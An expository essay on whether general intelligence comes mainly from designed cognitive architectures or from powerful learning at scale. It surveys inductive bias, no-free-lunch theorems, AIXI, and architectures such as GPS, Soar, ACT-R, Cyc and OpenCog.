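# Whether general intelligence depends more on cognitive architecture or on powerful learning algorithms

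## What the two sides claim

General intelligence is the ability to learn and carry out a very wide range of tasks, including unfamiliar ones. Researchers have wanted to build a machine with this ability since the 1950s, and have disagreed for just as long about where it would come from. Some expect it to come from the right *cognitive architecture*, the fixed arrangement of memories, processes and control that a system uses to think, for every task. Others expect a general learning method, given enough data and computation, to produce whatever arrangement is useful without anyone designing it by hand. Humans, the only working example, do not settle the question, because they are born with elaborate brains and then spend about two decades learning.

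In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the mathematician Alan Turing estimated how long it would take to directly write a program that could pass for a person in typed conversation. He produced about a thousand digits of program a day, so he calculated that sixty people might finish the job in fifty years if they threw nothing away. He therefore proposed writing a program that imitated a child's mind and then educating it. He reasoned that an adult mind comes from its initial state at birth, its education and its other experience. He hoped that the initial state resembled a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets".

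Turing did not expect to find a good child machine at the first attempt. The experimenter would teach one, see how well it learned, and then try another. Turing compared this process to evolution, with the machine's structure as the hereditary material and the experimenter's judgment as natural selection. He expected it to be faster than evolution because a person who can trace a weakness to its cause can often think of a change that would fix it. He also noted that a pupil taught only by reward and punishment receives no more information than the number of rewards and punishments, so he also wanted the teacher to be able to give orders in a language.

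Turing left open how much the child machine must contain at the start. It could be as simple as the general principles allow. Or it could have a complete system of logical inference built in, with most of its memory filled by definitions and propositions, each with a status such as established fact, conjecture or statement by an authority. The later dispute is largely about which of these designs to choose.

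### The positions and their vocabulary

The *architecture-first* view holds that general intelligence needs a particular arrangement of parts that learning at scale will not produce. The *learning-first* view holds that a general learning method will produce that arrangement, given enough data and computation. A common version of the learning-first view is the scaling hypothesis. *What General Intelligence Requires* (Bakshi, 2026) defines it as the claim that larger models, more data and more computation will yield systems approaching general intelligence, "perhaps in combination with architectural refinements". That qualification is a substantial concession to the architecture side, and a typical one. Almost everyone on the learning side cares how a network's parts connect, and designers of cognitive architectures nearly always include some learning mechanism. Bakshi, a lawyer, rejects both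 views in their pure form, arguing that some requirements of general intelligence lie in evolution, law and economic life, and that no advance in computing alone can meet them.

The computer scientist Pei Wang distinguishes the approaches by how researchers work. In *Artificial General Intelligence*, an online guide he began in 2007 and still updates, he describes an "integrated" strategy, in which researchers design the architecture and then build modules to fit it, and a "unified" strategy, in which they start from one core technique and extend it. Researchers using the integrated strategy have trouble separating the mental functions cleanly and getting them to work together. It is unclear whether any one technique can be extended far enough for the unified strategy to succeed. Wang also lists a "hybrid" strategy, in which researchers build the functions separately and connect them afterwards,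 at the risk that the functions rest on incompatible theories.

"Architecture" has at least three meanings in this literature, and arguments go wrong when people slide between them.

The sense of "architecture" most relevant to the dispute comes from psychology and early AI. Rosenbloom (2023), in *Thoughts on Architecture*, describes a cognitive architecture as a hypothesis about the fixed structures and processes that together yield a mind, natural or artificial. He helped create Soar, one of the best-known examples. His semi-formal equation is *system = architecture + variations*, where the architecture is fixed and the knowledge and skills vary. In practice, what counts as a cognitive architecture is vague. *A Review of 40 Years of Cognitive Architecture Research* (2016) notes that some surveys include Cyc, a large store of hand-written facts whose makers do not claim it has general intelligence.

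A *network architecture* is the pattern of connections in a neural network, set before training determines the weights. One example is the transformer, which underlies today's large language models. It fixes how numbers pass from one layer to the next, and it has no component designed specifically for long-term memory or planning.

The third thing is the *harness*, the software around a trained model that gives it memory, tools and a control loop. In *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses*, Pan, Zou and colleagues (2026) say the harness controls what the model sees, which tools it may call, where the system stores its state, when it checks results and when it stops. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarizes this as *agentic LLM = LLM + harness*, where LLM stands for large language model. A harness with a memory and a control cycle looks a good deal like a cognitive architecture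 in Rosenbloom's sense, while a wiring pattern alone looks much less like one. So an experiment in which a new wiring pattern lowers a network's error is weak evidence about whether a mind needs a separate memory for facts.

The "power" of learning is just as ambiguous. It can refer to the *learning algorithm*, the procedure that changes a system in response to data or reward; to the data; or to *compute*, the amount of calculation used, which researchers count in floating-point operations (FLOP). A laboratory that trains the same kind of network by the same procedure on ten times more text has increased data and compute without changing the algorithm. Much of what people credit to powerful learning algorithms comes from increases like these. Researchers describe the effects of such increases with scaling laws, fitted formulas that relate a model's error to its size, data or compute.

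"General" can also mean different things. Wang distinguishes between systems that can solve every problem humans can (the usual standard for language models), systems that can solve every computable problem, and systems that can at least attempt any problem they can represent. A design that looks sufficient by one of these standards may look hopeless by another.

### Four questions inside the dispute

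Part of the disagreement comes from treating separate questions as one. The first is whether general intelligence requires a particular architecture or is only more efficient to achieve with one. The second is whether engineers have to design any architecture that is needed or whether training can produce it. Whatever the answers, a laboratory still has to guess where the next improvement will come from. It can consistently hold that no particular architecture is necessary and that a better one is still the best investment this year.

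The claim that general intelligence requires a particular architecture is universal, so a single counterexample refutes it. If the claim is that a machine needs a separate store of symbols, a generally intelligent machine without one would settle the argument in favour of learning. Supporting the claim is harder. One failure by the largest existing network is weak evidence, because the next network may succeed. Failures that persist while data and compute grow a hundredfold, and that disappear when engineers add the missing part, would be much stronger evidence. Mathematical limits on a given design are also evidence. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) leans towards general-purpose learners, yet points out that a transformer spends a bounded amount of computation on each input, which prevents it from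 carrying out many simple algorithms that would generalise well. The paper suggests variable computation and an external memory as remedies, and both are changes of architecture. This shows at most that a particular design is insufficient, and does not identify the one that would suffice.

Efficiency is the easiest part of the dispute to measure. Experimenters can train two designs to the same performance and compare how much compute and data each used. The *compute-equivalent gain* of a new method is the factor by which it cuts the compute needed to reach the same performance, and *sample efficiency* is how little data a learner needs to reach a given level of skill. Large factors favour the architecture side, especially if they grow as systems get bigger, while factors that are near one or shrink with scale favour the learning side. An architecture can save a factor of a thousand and still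 be unnecessary in principle, though at a factor of a billion that distinction would matter little in practice.

Even if general intelligence requires a particular arrangement, such as a *world model* (an internal model that predicts how the environment will change, including in response to actions), a person may not have to design it. Rosenbloom explains that architectures come in layers. A computer's fixed hardware runs a program, and if that program stays fixed for long enough, it is itself an architecture for whatever runs on top. Similarly, training might produce a stable arrangement of memory and control in a network's weights, even if the network's wiring pattern contains no such arrangement. The learning side's case is stronger if researchers find that a trained network relies on such an arrangement, or if an automatic search finds better arrangements than engineers do. The architecture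 side's case is stronger if designed parts keep outperforming learned ones, and if an *ablation*, an experiment that removes or replaces one component to measure its contribution, causes a loss in performance that further training does not repair.

Whether architecture or learning will produce the next gain depends on how much a laboratory would improve its systems by putting a little more effort into new designs, compared with putting the same effort into data and compute. Evidence that returns to scale are flattening while new designs bring jumps in performance would favour architecture. Learning would have the stronger case if returns to scale stayed steady and the advantages of new designs faded in larger systems. People on both sides often use such evidence to argue about what general intelligence requires, but it is a poor guide to that because the answer can change from year to year.

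### Inductive bias

All of these questions involve *inductive bias*, which is whatever makes a learner prefer some solutions to others before it sees data. Turing, for example, was asking about inductive bias when he asked about the contents of the child machine.

Suppose that two quantities are related by a straight line, and that an instrument records ten evenly spaced points on it, each with a random error of typical size σ. One analyst fits a straight line, which has two adjustable coefficients. Another fits a degree-9 polynomial, which has ten. Both choose the coefficients that minimise the squared distance to the points. For fits of this kind statistics supplies an exact rule: at the measured points, the expected squared gap between the fitted curve and the truth is

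$$\sigma^2 \, \frac{p}{n}$$

where $p$ is the number of coefficients and $n$ the number of points. The straight line therefore has an expected squared error of 0.2σ². The polynomial has 1.0σ², the whole of the noise, because with ten coefficients it can pass through all ten points and does. It does worse in the gaps. Halfway between the first point and the second, its typical error is about 6σ, against about 0.5σ for the line.

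If the instrument records 10,000 points, the expected squared errors fall to 0.0002σ² for the line and 0.001σ² for the polynomial, or typical errors of roughly 1.4 and 3.2 per cent of σ. For most purposes the analysts now agree. The polynomial still needs 50 points to do as well as the line does with 10, and 50,000 to do as well as the line does with 10,000. The right bias therefore cuts the data needed by a factor of five at every sample size, but once data are plentiful the error is too small for this to matter.

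The wrong bias causes a different problem. If the truth had been the curve $y = x^2$ between −1 and 1, the best possible straight line would have a root-mean-square error of about 0.3, whether there were ten data points or ten million. The polynomial would keep getting closer to the curve as data were added. Learning-first researchers fear that built-in structure will help early and then limit performance in this way. The ten-point case is what architecture-first researchers fear, because a flexible learner can fit everything it has seen and be badly wrong about the rest.

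There is a middle way between these cases. Goldblum and colleagues kept a high-degree polynomial but penalised each coefficient in proportion to the square of its degree, so that the fit used higher powers only when they reduced the error enough to outweigh the penalty. This learner did at least about as well as a low-degree polynomial when data were scarce and as a high-degree polynomial when they were abundant. The researchers then combined a small image-recognition network that does well on small datasets with a large one that does well on big datasets, adding a penalty that favoured the small one, and the combination had the strengths of both. They conclude that designers should replace hard restrictions with soft preferences. This is good advice where it applies, but someone still has to choose the preference, as the researchers did in both experiments.

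### Why some bias is always necessary

Could a clever enough learner do without any bias? David Wolpert's *no-free-lunch theorems*, from the 1990s, rule this out. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, give a compact version. Take every possible rule that assigns one of a set of labels $Y$ to each of a finite set of objects, and treat all these rules as equally likely. Let any learner see the correct labels of some of the objects. Its expected rate of error on the others is

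$$\frac{|Y|-1}{|Y|}$$

where $|Y|$ is the number of labels. With two labels that is one half, and with ten labels it is 90 per cent, exactly what blind guessing achieves.

The proof is short. If each of four objects is labeled yes or no, there are sixteen possible rules for labeling them. Once the learner has seen three of the labels, two equally likely rules remain, one that labels the fourth object yes and one that labels it no. The three labels carry no information about the fourth, so no method can use them to predict it better than chance.

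*What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (Wolpert, 2020) applies the theorems to cross-validation, in which scientists commonly hold back some data and choose the method that predicts it best. Averaged over all possible problems, choosing the method that predicts it worst works just as well. Wolpert uses the assumption that all problems are equally likely as a tool and does not believe it is true. His positive result is that a learner's performance depends on how well it is "aligned" with the problems it actually meets. He expresses this as an inner product of two lists of numbers, one that describes only the learner and one that describes only the world.

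The theorem shows only that a learner needs some bias, which could be as weak as a preference for simple explanations. It doesn't prove that each domain needs its own specially designed learner, as architecture-first writers sometimes claim. Goldblum and colleagues present evidence that such a weak bias can achieve a lot. They took tables of data on subjects such as clicks on advertisements and airline delays, laid out the columns as if they were pixels, and trained small image-recognition networks on them. The networks predicted well, although neighbouring columns of a table have nothing like the spatial structure of a photograph. The researchers also tested GPT-3, a language model from 2020, on number sequences generated by short arithmetic formulas, and found that the probability it gave to a sequence fell exponentially as the shortest formula for it grew longer. Even GPT-2 models with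 random weights, which had learned nothing, favoured simple sequences. This last result gives both sides some support, because it is evidence for a general-purpose bias but locates that bias in the architecture, before any learning. All these experiments tested prediction on fairly small problems, which is very different from acting in the world over months.

### What unlimited compute would allow

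At the opposite limit, suppose that calculation is free. In the 1960s the mathematician Ray Solomonoff described a method of prediction that turns the preference for simplicity into a formula. It relies on *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that prints a given string of symbols. A million ones in a row has a very short program, whereas the record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has none much shorter than itself. Solomonoff gave each string $x$ the weight

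$$M(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x*} 2^{-\ell(p)}$$

Here $U$ is a universal computer, which can run any program. The sum covers every program $p$ whose output begins with $x$, and $\ell(p)$ is the program's length in bits. Each extra bit halves a program's contribution, so a 20-bit program counts 1,024 times as much as a 30-bit one. The next symbol is predicted by comparing the weights of the possible continuations. If some program generates the sequence, the total number of wrong predictions stays below a multiple of the sequence's Kolmogorov complexity, even over an infinite future. Choosing a different $U$ changes this bound only by a constant.

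Solomonoff's method only predicts. Marcus Hutter extended it to action in a theoretical agent called AIXI, which Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes in one line:

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k r_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}\,[r_k+\cdots+r_m]\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,a_1\ldots a_m)=o_1r_1\ldots o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The formula is easiest to read from the right. Each $q$ is a program that might be the environment. Given the agent's actions $a_1$ to $a_m$, it returns observations $o$ and numerical rewards $r$. The last sum includes only the programs that reproduce everything the agent has seen so far, together with one imagined future, and weights them by simplicity as Solomonoff did. The square bracket adds up the rewards from the present step $k$ to the end of the agent's life at step $m$. The alternating sums and maxima do the planning for every remaining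 step, with each sum averaging over what the environment might do next and each maximum picking the best reply. Finally, "arg max" selects the first action of the best plan.

Hutter argues that his AIXI agent could learn any task that is learnable at all. If he is right, the learning-first view is true in the limit, with an inductive bias that can be written in one line. However, the agent's perfect record of its history and its search through all its possible futures are built in. Logic is not in the formula, but Hutter expects it to emerge wherever it helps the agent collect reward. Rosenbloom cites AIXI as an example of a simple cognitive architecture, one that relies on a few very general mechanisms.

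Hutter later helped raise a serious objection to his own optimism. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) proved that AIXI's behaviour can depend drastically on the choice of the universal computer $U$, which for pure prediction changes the error bound by only a constant. They constructed a choice that gives high initial weight to a world in which any departure from some arbitrary policy brings zero reward for ever. An AIXI agent with this starting point follows the policy as long as its expected reward stays above a small threshold, so it doesn't find out that the punishment does not exist. A predictor avoids this problem because it sees its mistakes and can correct them. Even with unlimited computation, then, an agent needs a reasonable initial bias, and perhaps an added mechanism for exploration, which can reduce the problem.

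The AIXI formula also can't be run. It is only "limit-computable", which means a machine could approach the right action by calculating for longer, but would have no general way to tell when it had reached it. The search would be infeasible anyway, since there are about 10^30 programs of just 100 bits, the length of about a dozen characters of text. Practical versions have to simplify the problem. One of them, MC-AIXI-CTW, takes its prediction method from data compression and its method of sampling possible futures from computer Go. It learned noughts and crosses, a simplified poker and Pacman by trial and error, without being told the rules. Its designers had to choose which explanations to include and how the program would search them, which are decisions about inductive bias and architecture.

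A learner with no bias fails however much it computes, while one with unlimited compute could manage with very little bias, at least for prediction. Every real system has finite data and compute and falls between these two limits, so they do not settle the practical dispute. It is still unknown how much structure is worth having at the amounts of data and compute that people can actually obtain, and whether engineers or training should supply it. In the polynomial example, the two sides disagree about whether AI today is in the position of having ten points or ten thousand, and about whether anyone knows that the true function is a straight line.

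## Programs designed as whole minds, 1957 to 2017

For about sixty years, most researchers who set out to build a complete artificial mind expected to design its structure themselves. At first they had little choice, because a computer in 1957 held only a few thousand words in its fast memory and there was hardly any machine-readable text for a program to learn from. But researchers could ask people to think aloud as they solved a problem, record their steps, and program a machine to follow them.

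### The General Problem Solver

Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon began work on the General Problem Solver, or GPS, in 1957, soon after they had written a program that proved theorems in logic. They separated the problem-solving method from the descriptions of particular problems so that one program could work on many. Its main method was *means-ends analysis*, in which the program compares the present situation with the goal, picks the most important difference, and looks up an action that reduces differences of that kind. If the rules do not yet allow the action, the program makes meeting the action's conditions a new goal and repeats the steps.

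In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, three discs of different sizes are stacked on the left-hand of three pegs, with the largest at the bottom. The player must move them all to the right-hand peg, one at a time, without ever placing a disc on a smaller one. GPS finds all three discs on the wrong peg and deals with the largest first, because that difference is the hardest to remove. The large disc cannot move to the right-hand peg until the other two are on the middle peg, so getting them there becomes a new goal. GPS again starts with the larger disc, the medium one, but the small disc is on top of it. The small disc has to go to the right-hand peg to leave the middle one free, and that move is legal. The medium disc then goes to the middle peg, the small disc joins it, and the large disc moves to the right-hand peg. The program compares again, finds the medium disc out of place, and finishes in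 three more moves, for a total of seven, the fewest possible.

GPS could work on many kinds of problem, but only after a person had prepared each one. Someone had to list the objects and actions, name the kinds of difference, rank them by difficulty, and fill in the table that matched differences to actions. Much of the program's success depended on the ranking. In the Tower of Hanoi, if the smallest disc were ranked as the most difficult, the program would move it into place first, move it again to place the medium disc, and then move both to free the large one. By 1969 George Ernst and Newell had applied GPS to eleven kinds of task, including symbolic integration and parsing sentences. All the tasks were small, and working on one did not make the program better at the next.

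### Newell's case for a complete architecture

Newell turned to the design of the whole mind in a 1973 paper, *You Can't Play 20 Questions with Nature and Win*. He complained that psychologists studied one small phenomenon after another and treated each as a choice between two answers, such as whether people search their memory one item at a time or all at once. He listed dozens of these phenomena and doubted that decades more of this work would add up to an understanding of the mind. Part of the trouble was that people have several methods for almost any task, so an experimenter who does not know which one a subject is using can always devise another small model to fit the latest result.

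Newell wanted models that could carry out whole tasks and that specified what the mind does at each step. Ideally, one program would do many tasks, so a model of memory designed to fit one experiment would also have to work in all the others. Wang cites Newell's paper as the argument for designing an architecture before its modules. The argument is a good one about how to do psychology, but it gives engineers less guidance because a single large network trained on many tasks would also meet Newell's demand.

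In the same year, Newell proposed the *production system* as a form for such a program. A production is a rule of the form "if these conditions hold, do this". The program keeps its rules in long-term memory and checks their conditions against a working memory that describes the current situation. A rule whose conditions match can act, changing the working memory and therefore which rules match next. Because the order of steps is not fixed in advance, a programmer or a learning mechanism can add a rule without rewriting the others.

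### How Soar works

Soar, which first ran in 1982, was Newell's fullest answer to his own challenge. Laird, Newell and Rosenbloom (1987) presented it as an architecture for general intelligence, descended from GPS. Their first hypothesis was that general intelligence requires a system of symbols, a view that Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn defended in 1988 against advocates of neural networks. Soar treats every task as a search through a *problem space*, made up of possible states and the operators that turn one state into another. In a routine task, the program knows enough to pick the right operator each time, so the search never branches.

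Soar's working memory holds the current goals, the state of the problem, and preferences about what to do. Every item must connect, directly or through other items, to a node that represents a state, but *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar* (2022) explains that the number of items is unlimited. In the 1987 version, all long-term knowledge was stored as productions.

Soar runs in *decision cycles*, each with two phases. In the first, all productions whose conditions match fire in parallel, and each adds something to working memory. These additions may cause more productions to match, so the phase continues until none has anything to add. Productions can influence the choice made in the second phase only by adding preferences, for example that one operator is acceptable, better than another, or ruled out. In the second phase, a fixed procedure uses the preferences to select the next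 operator, state or problem space.

Because each production rule contributes its preference independently, adding a few can change how the whole program works. A rule favouring operators that lead to higher-scoring states makes Soar climb towards the best score. A rule favouring operators that reduce the difference from the goal produces means-ends analysis. Laird and colleagues obtained more than twenty standard search methods this way. Earlier programmers had usually written a separate procedure for each.

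Soar reaches an *impasse* when its preferences do not determine what to do next. In the 1987 version, this could happen because several options tied, the preferences contradicted each other, every option was rejected, or no rule could carry out the chosen operator and so nothing changed. Soar responds to any impasse by creating a subgoal to resolve it. It works on the subgoal with the same rules and decision cycle as on the original task, and may reach further impasses on the way. All of its subgoals arise this way, so programmers do not have to write a goal hierarchy into the program.

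### From an impasse to a new rule

*Chunking*, Soar's learning mechanism, turns the result of each subgoal into a production. Laird and colleagues demonstrate it on the eight-puzzle, in which a player slides numbered tiles around a frame with one empty cell:

```
start        goal
2 8 3        1 2 3
1 6 4        8   4
7   5        7 6 5
```

At the start, the 6 can slide down, the 7 can slide right, or the 5 can slide left. If no production ranks any of these moves above the others, they tie, and Soar creates a subgoal to choose one. A few general-purpose rules that come with the architecture propose evaluating each move in turn. Soar starts with the 6, but no production directly gives the value of that move, so Soar reaches a second impasse and creates a second subgoal. Within that subgoal, it tries the move on an internal copy of the board. A rule written for this puzzle gives a move 1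 point if the tile arrives where it belongs, −1 if the tile leaves the place where it belongs, and 0 otherwise. The 6 belongs at the bottom centre, so the move scores 1.

That score resolves the second impasse, and chunking now builds a rule from it. The mechanism works backwards from the score through the productions that led to it, and collects the facts they tested that were already in working memory before the subgoal began. These become the conditions of the new rule, and the score becomes its action. Labels that stood for particular objects become variables. In words, the rule is:

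*If Soar is evaluating a move in the eight-puzzle, and the move slides a tile into the empty cell, and that cell is where the tile belongs in the goal, then the move scores 1.*

The number 6 does not appear in the rule because no production on the path to the score had tested it, so the rule applies to any tile. Next time, Soar can score such a move at once, without reaching an impasse or trying the move on an internal board. The other two moves both score −1 here, so Soar slides the 6 down.

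Without learning, Soar examined 20 states to solve one eight-puzzle problem. When its learning mechanism, chunking, was switched on, it examined 15, because rules learned from early moves helped with later ones. On a second attempt it needed only 10. After practice on a different eight-puzzle problem, it needed 16 to solve the original. Chunking also worked on part of a commercial job, fitting together the components of computers ordered from the Digital Equipment Corporation. One small order took 1,731 decision cycles without learning, or about 29 minutes on the researchers' workstation. The same order took 485 cycles while Soar was learning and 7 on a rerun.

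Soar reached the figure of 7 by repeating an order it had already worked through, so the result is less impressive than it looks. When the researchers ran a more knowledgeable version on fifteen different orders, the first pass with learning saved only 14 per cent of the cycles. Most of that saving came from repetition within an order, and little carried over from one order to another. Reruns of the same fifteen orders saved 49 per cent, and 84 per cent after a second round of learning. Hand-written knowledge also saved more cycles than learned rules on a first attempt. Two extra productions from a programmer cut the small order from 1,731 cycles to 243, whereas Soar added 59 of its own and still needed 485.

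How widely a learned rule applied depended on how someone had described the task. In another version of the eight-puzzle, Soar needed 112 productions to store a complete set of move sequences when the board was described as a simple grid of numbers. Describing it by the relations between tiles and the places where they belonged cut the number to 61, and the rules then also worked for rotated and mirrored positions. Soar could not have found the better description itself, so a person still had to supply the terms in which it could learn, as a person had supplied the differences for GPS. Laird and colleagues listed the creation of new representations among the abilities Soar still lacked, along with learning new tasks automatically and recovering from rules that were too general.

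### When learning slowed the program down

A learned rule saves reasoning, but the program has to check the rule's conditions every time the situation changes. If checking takes longer than the reasoning the rule saves, learning makes the program slower. Researchers call this the *utility problem*. In Soar, its most extreme form involved single rules that took extraordinarily long to check. *The Problem of Expensive Chunks and its Solution by Restricting Expressiveness* (Tambe, Newell and Rosenbloom, 1990) measured the effects of chunking on eight tasks. The last column gives the speed of the whole matching process after learning, with 1 as the speed before.

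| Task | Reduction in number of actions | Increase in time per action | Speed after learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magic square | 6.6 times | 25 times | 0.25 |
| 2-Queens | 5.2 times | 17 times | 0.32 |
| Finding a path on a grid | 13.5 times | 17 times | 0.85 |
| Eight-puzzle | 6.5 times | 6.7 times | 0.99 |
| Farmer | 11.1 times | 2.2 times | 5.0 |
| Monkey and bananas | 6.2 times | 1.2 times | 5.2 |
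| Water jugs | 9.1 times | 1.8 times | 5.2 |
| Syllogisms | 11.6 times | 1.1 times | 10.3 |

Chunking cut the number of actions in every task, but the magic-square program ran four times slower after learning five rules. Tambe and colleagues attribute the slowdown to the matcher, the part of Soar that finds which rules apply. Suppose a learned rule tests whether a path of ten links joins two points on a map, and each point has three onward links. The matcher may have to follow 3^10, or 59,049, partial paths to check that one rule. When Soar originally searched for the path, other rules could steer it away from dead ends, but they can't guide the matcher, which runs a fixed process to the end. Matching is NP-hard in the worst case, which means that no known method keeps the time it takes from growing explosively as rules get larger.

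The researchers found only these four slow tasks among several dozen in Soar's history. They still thought the problem was serious, because a system that learns all the time cannot rely on a person to notice a bad rule and rewrite it. They proposed restricting the language in which productions describe the world, essentially by allowing each attribute of an object only one value. Paths inside a rule could then no longer branch, so the computation needed to check a rule grew only in proportion to its length. However, the restriction made programmers describe some tasks more awkwardly.

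Researchers also worried that even rules that were quick to match would slow the program down if it accumulated enough of them. Robert Doorenbos, also at Carnegie Mellon, had largely solved that problem for Soar by 1993 with a better matcher, and ran systems with more than 100,000 learned rules. Engineering could therefore greatly reduce the utility problem, but the episode clearly shows an architecture limiting the learning inside it. The memory format and the matcher determined whether a correct learned rule was useful, and chunking could not change either of them.

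Soar's designers later gave up two of their early hypotheses, that chunking is the general mechanism of learning and that productions are enough for all long-term memory. *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture* (Laird, 2022) describes a version with reinforcement learning, separate memories for facts and past experiences, and a system for spatial and visual reasoning. This version has controlled robots and characters in computer games. The added parts strengthen the case that a mind needs several kinds of memory and learning. They also count against the idea that people can identify the necessary parts in advance, since the designers had hoped to need far fewer.

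### ACT-R and human response times

John Anderson and his colleagues, also at Carnegie Mellon, developed ACT-R primarily to explain human thought. Like Soar, it has productions, but it keeps its facts in a separate declarative memory. *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents* (2026) describes a cycle in which productions can match only the contents of a few small buffers, which hold the current goal, a retrieved fact, and sensory and motor information. ACT-R selects one of the matching productions based on their learned usefulness, and that production may change a buffer, start a movement or request another fact from memory.

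Numbers attached to the facts determine which ones ACT-R can retrieve and how quickly. Apart from some random noise, the *activation* of fact $i$ is

$$A_i = \ln\Big(\sum_k t_k^{-d}\Big) + \sum_j W_j S_{ji}$$

In the first term, $t_k$ is the time since the $k$-th use of the fact, and $d$ is the decay rate, which modellers usually set at 0.5. Frequent and recent use therefore raises activation. The second term adds the effect of context. Each item $j$ now in attention has a weight $W_j$, and $S_{ji}$ is the strength of its association with the fact. The time to retrieve the fact is $Fe^{-A_i}$, where $F$ is a constant that the modeller fits to the data.

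If context is ignored, a fact used once, 100 seconds ago, takes $10F$ to retrieve. If it had been used four times at about that time, it would take $2.5F$. If it had been used once, 400 seconds ago, it would take $20F$, so a fourfold delay doubles the retrieval time. The second term explains the result of an experiment by Anderson in which people memorised sentences that placed characters in locations, such as a hippie in a park. They recognised a sentence in about 1.1 seconds if its character and location appeared in no other sentence, and in about 1.4 seconds if each appeared in three. ACT-R reproduces the slowdown because an item linked to more facts has a weaker association with each.

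Researchers have fitted ACT-R models to human timing and errors in many such experiments, in areas from arithmetic to driving. Few cognitive architectures have been compared with as much data. These results test a theory of human memory, however, and a machine could be generally intelligent without forgetting at a human rate. The breadth of the evidence is also somewhat misleading, because in most cases a researcher writes a separate set of productions for the experiment, and the model uses a small fraction of the architecture. In 1973 Newell asked for single systems that match human behaviour closely across many domains, but Rosenbloom (2025) notes in *A Qualitative Comparative Evaluation of Cognitive and Generative Theories* that such systems have proved hard to build.

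### Cyc and the missing knowledge

Douglas Lenat thought machines needed knowledge more than a new mechanism. People understand each other because they share millions of facts too obvious to write down, such as that the dead do not go shopping. In 1984 he started Cyc at a research consortium in Austin, Texas, to write these facts into a computer by hand. His staff would express them in a formal logical language until the program had enough background to read ordinary text and learn the rest on its own. Lenat hoped to reach that point in the mid-1990s. According to Wang's guide, the team expected to enter at least a million facts.

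Lenat led the Cyc project until he died in 2023, working from the mid-1990s at his own company, Cycorp. By his death, Cyc had about 30 million assertions and had taken about 2,000 person-years of work and 200 million dollars, according to an estimate by Yuxi Liu, who published a history of the project in 2025. Hospitals, companies and government agencies paid for applications in limited areas. Cyc did not reach the hoped-for stage of doing most of its own learning by reading.

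More knowledge also made reasoning harder. Cyc's language could express almost anything, but general methods of proof were too slow to use on millions of statements in it. The staff kept the language and added more than a thousand specialised reasoning modules, each fast on its own kind of question, which made the architecture more complicated. Tambe and colleagues had faced the same conflict between expressiveness and speed on a smaller scale in Soar, and had chosen a less expressive language.

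Cyc is good evidence that a very large store of hand-written facts does not by itself make a system start learning. The team wrote about thirty times as many facts as it had originally estimated. Lenat may still have been right that AI systems lacked everyday knowledge. Language models later acquired a far broader but less reliable stock of it from text, through a kind of learning that Cyc did not have.

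### BICA, LIDA and OpenCog

During the 1970s and 1980s most AI researchers moved on to specialised problems. According to Wang, calls to return to general-purpose systems reappeared between about 2004 and 2007. In 2005 the American defence research agency DARPA launched its Biologically Inspired Cognitive Architectures programme (BICA). Teams of psychologists, neuroscientists and computer scientists were to design minds based on the human brain in the first phase and build them in the next. They produced designs and a proposed set of tests, with the abilities of a small child as the benchmark. DARPA then ended the programme without funding construction, so BICA never tested whether the designs would work. An annual conference series and some collaborations survived.

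Stan Franklin's group at the University of Memphis built the Intelligent Distribution Agent, IDA, which negotiated with American sailors by email about their next posting, a job previously done by human specialists. Its architecture followed a psychological theory in which many unconscious processes compete for access to a *global workspace*, and the winner's content becomes available to all the others. Its successor, LIDA, added several forms of learning and a cycle of perception, competition and action that takes roughly a third of a second. The group released a software framework and used it to reproduce some experiments on human attention and reaction time. IDA did useful work in one narrow job. LIDA has a more general design, but it has not shown comparable competence across many jobs.

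OpenCog, which Ben Goertzel and others started in 2008 as an open-source project, combined more techniques than either. Its programs for logical inference, evolutionary search and the control of attention all read and write one large network of weighted symbols. Goertzel's central idea, which he called "cognitive synergy", was that when one technique gets stuck, another should be able to supply what it needs. The project produced a usable shared memory and several working components, which developers applied to virtual animals, humanoid robots and the analysis of genetic data. It did not show the large gains in general ability that synergy was supposed to bring, and its developers later began rewriting the whole system as Hyperon.

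### A common design and its modest results

By 2017 some of these researchers agreed enough to write down a common design. John Laird, Paul Rosenbloom and Christian Lebiere, a long-standing developer of ACT-R, called it a "standard model of the mind", and it later became known as the Common Model of Cognition. It draws on Soar, ACT-R and Sigma, Rosenbloom's newer architecture. A central working memory connects perception, movement and two long-term memories, one for skills and one for facts. The system selects one action about every 50 milliseconds, and complex thought consists of long sequences of these steps. The memories contain symbols with attached numbers that affect how the symbols are retrieved and used. The system learns continually, as a side effect of performing tasks.

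Andrea Stocco and colleagues used the model in 2021 to predict how major circuits in the human brain connect, and Rosenbloom reports that its predictions were more accurate than those of standard neuroscience models. This supports the model as a rough plan of the human mind, but it is much weaker evidence about what a machine needs, because evolution may have found only one of many workable arrangements. The agreement among the three architectures is also not fully independent, since Soar and ACT-R both grew out of production systems at Carnegie Mellon and Rosenbloom had helped build Soar before Sigma.

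Rosenbloom's 2025 comparison of these designs with generative neural networks, chiefly language models, judges the bare architectures separately from the complete systems. Cognitive architectures include more of the mechanisms he thinks a mind needs, such as several memories, learning during use, and the ability to reason about one's own reasoning. But complete generative systems perform a far wider range of tasks, because training gives them vast amounts of knowledge. He acknowledged that reinforcement learning and prompts that ask for intermediate steps had given them limited forms of deliberate reasoning. Laboratories have since narrowed the gap in reasoning further by training models to reason at length before they answer.

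He sees no reason in principle why a cognitive architecture could not acquire equally broad knowledge, but says none comes close without including a generative model. Programmers still write much of the knowledge by hand, which he treats as a sign that the learning mechanisms are incomplete. He also says useful shared benchmarks are lacking because each architecture falls short in its own way. Without them, researchers had difficulty telling whether the field was improving.

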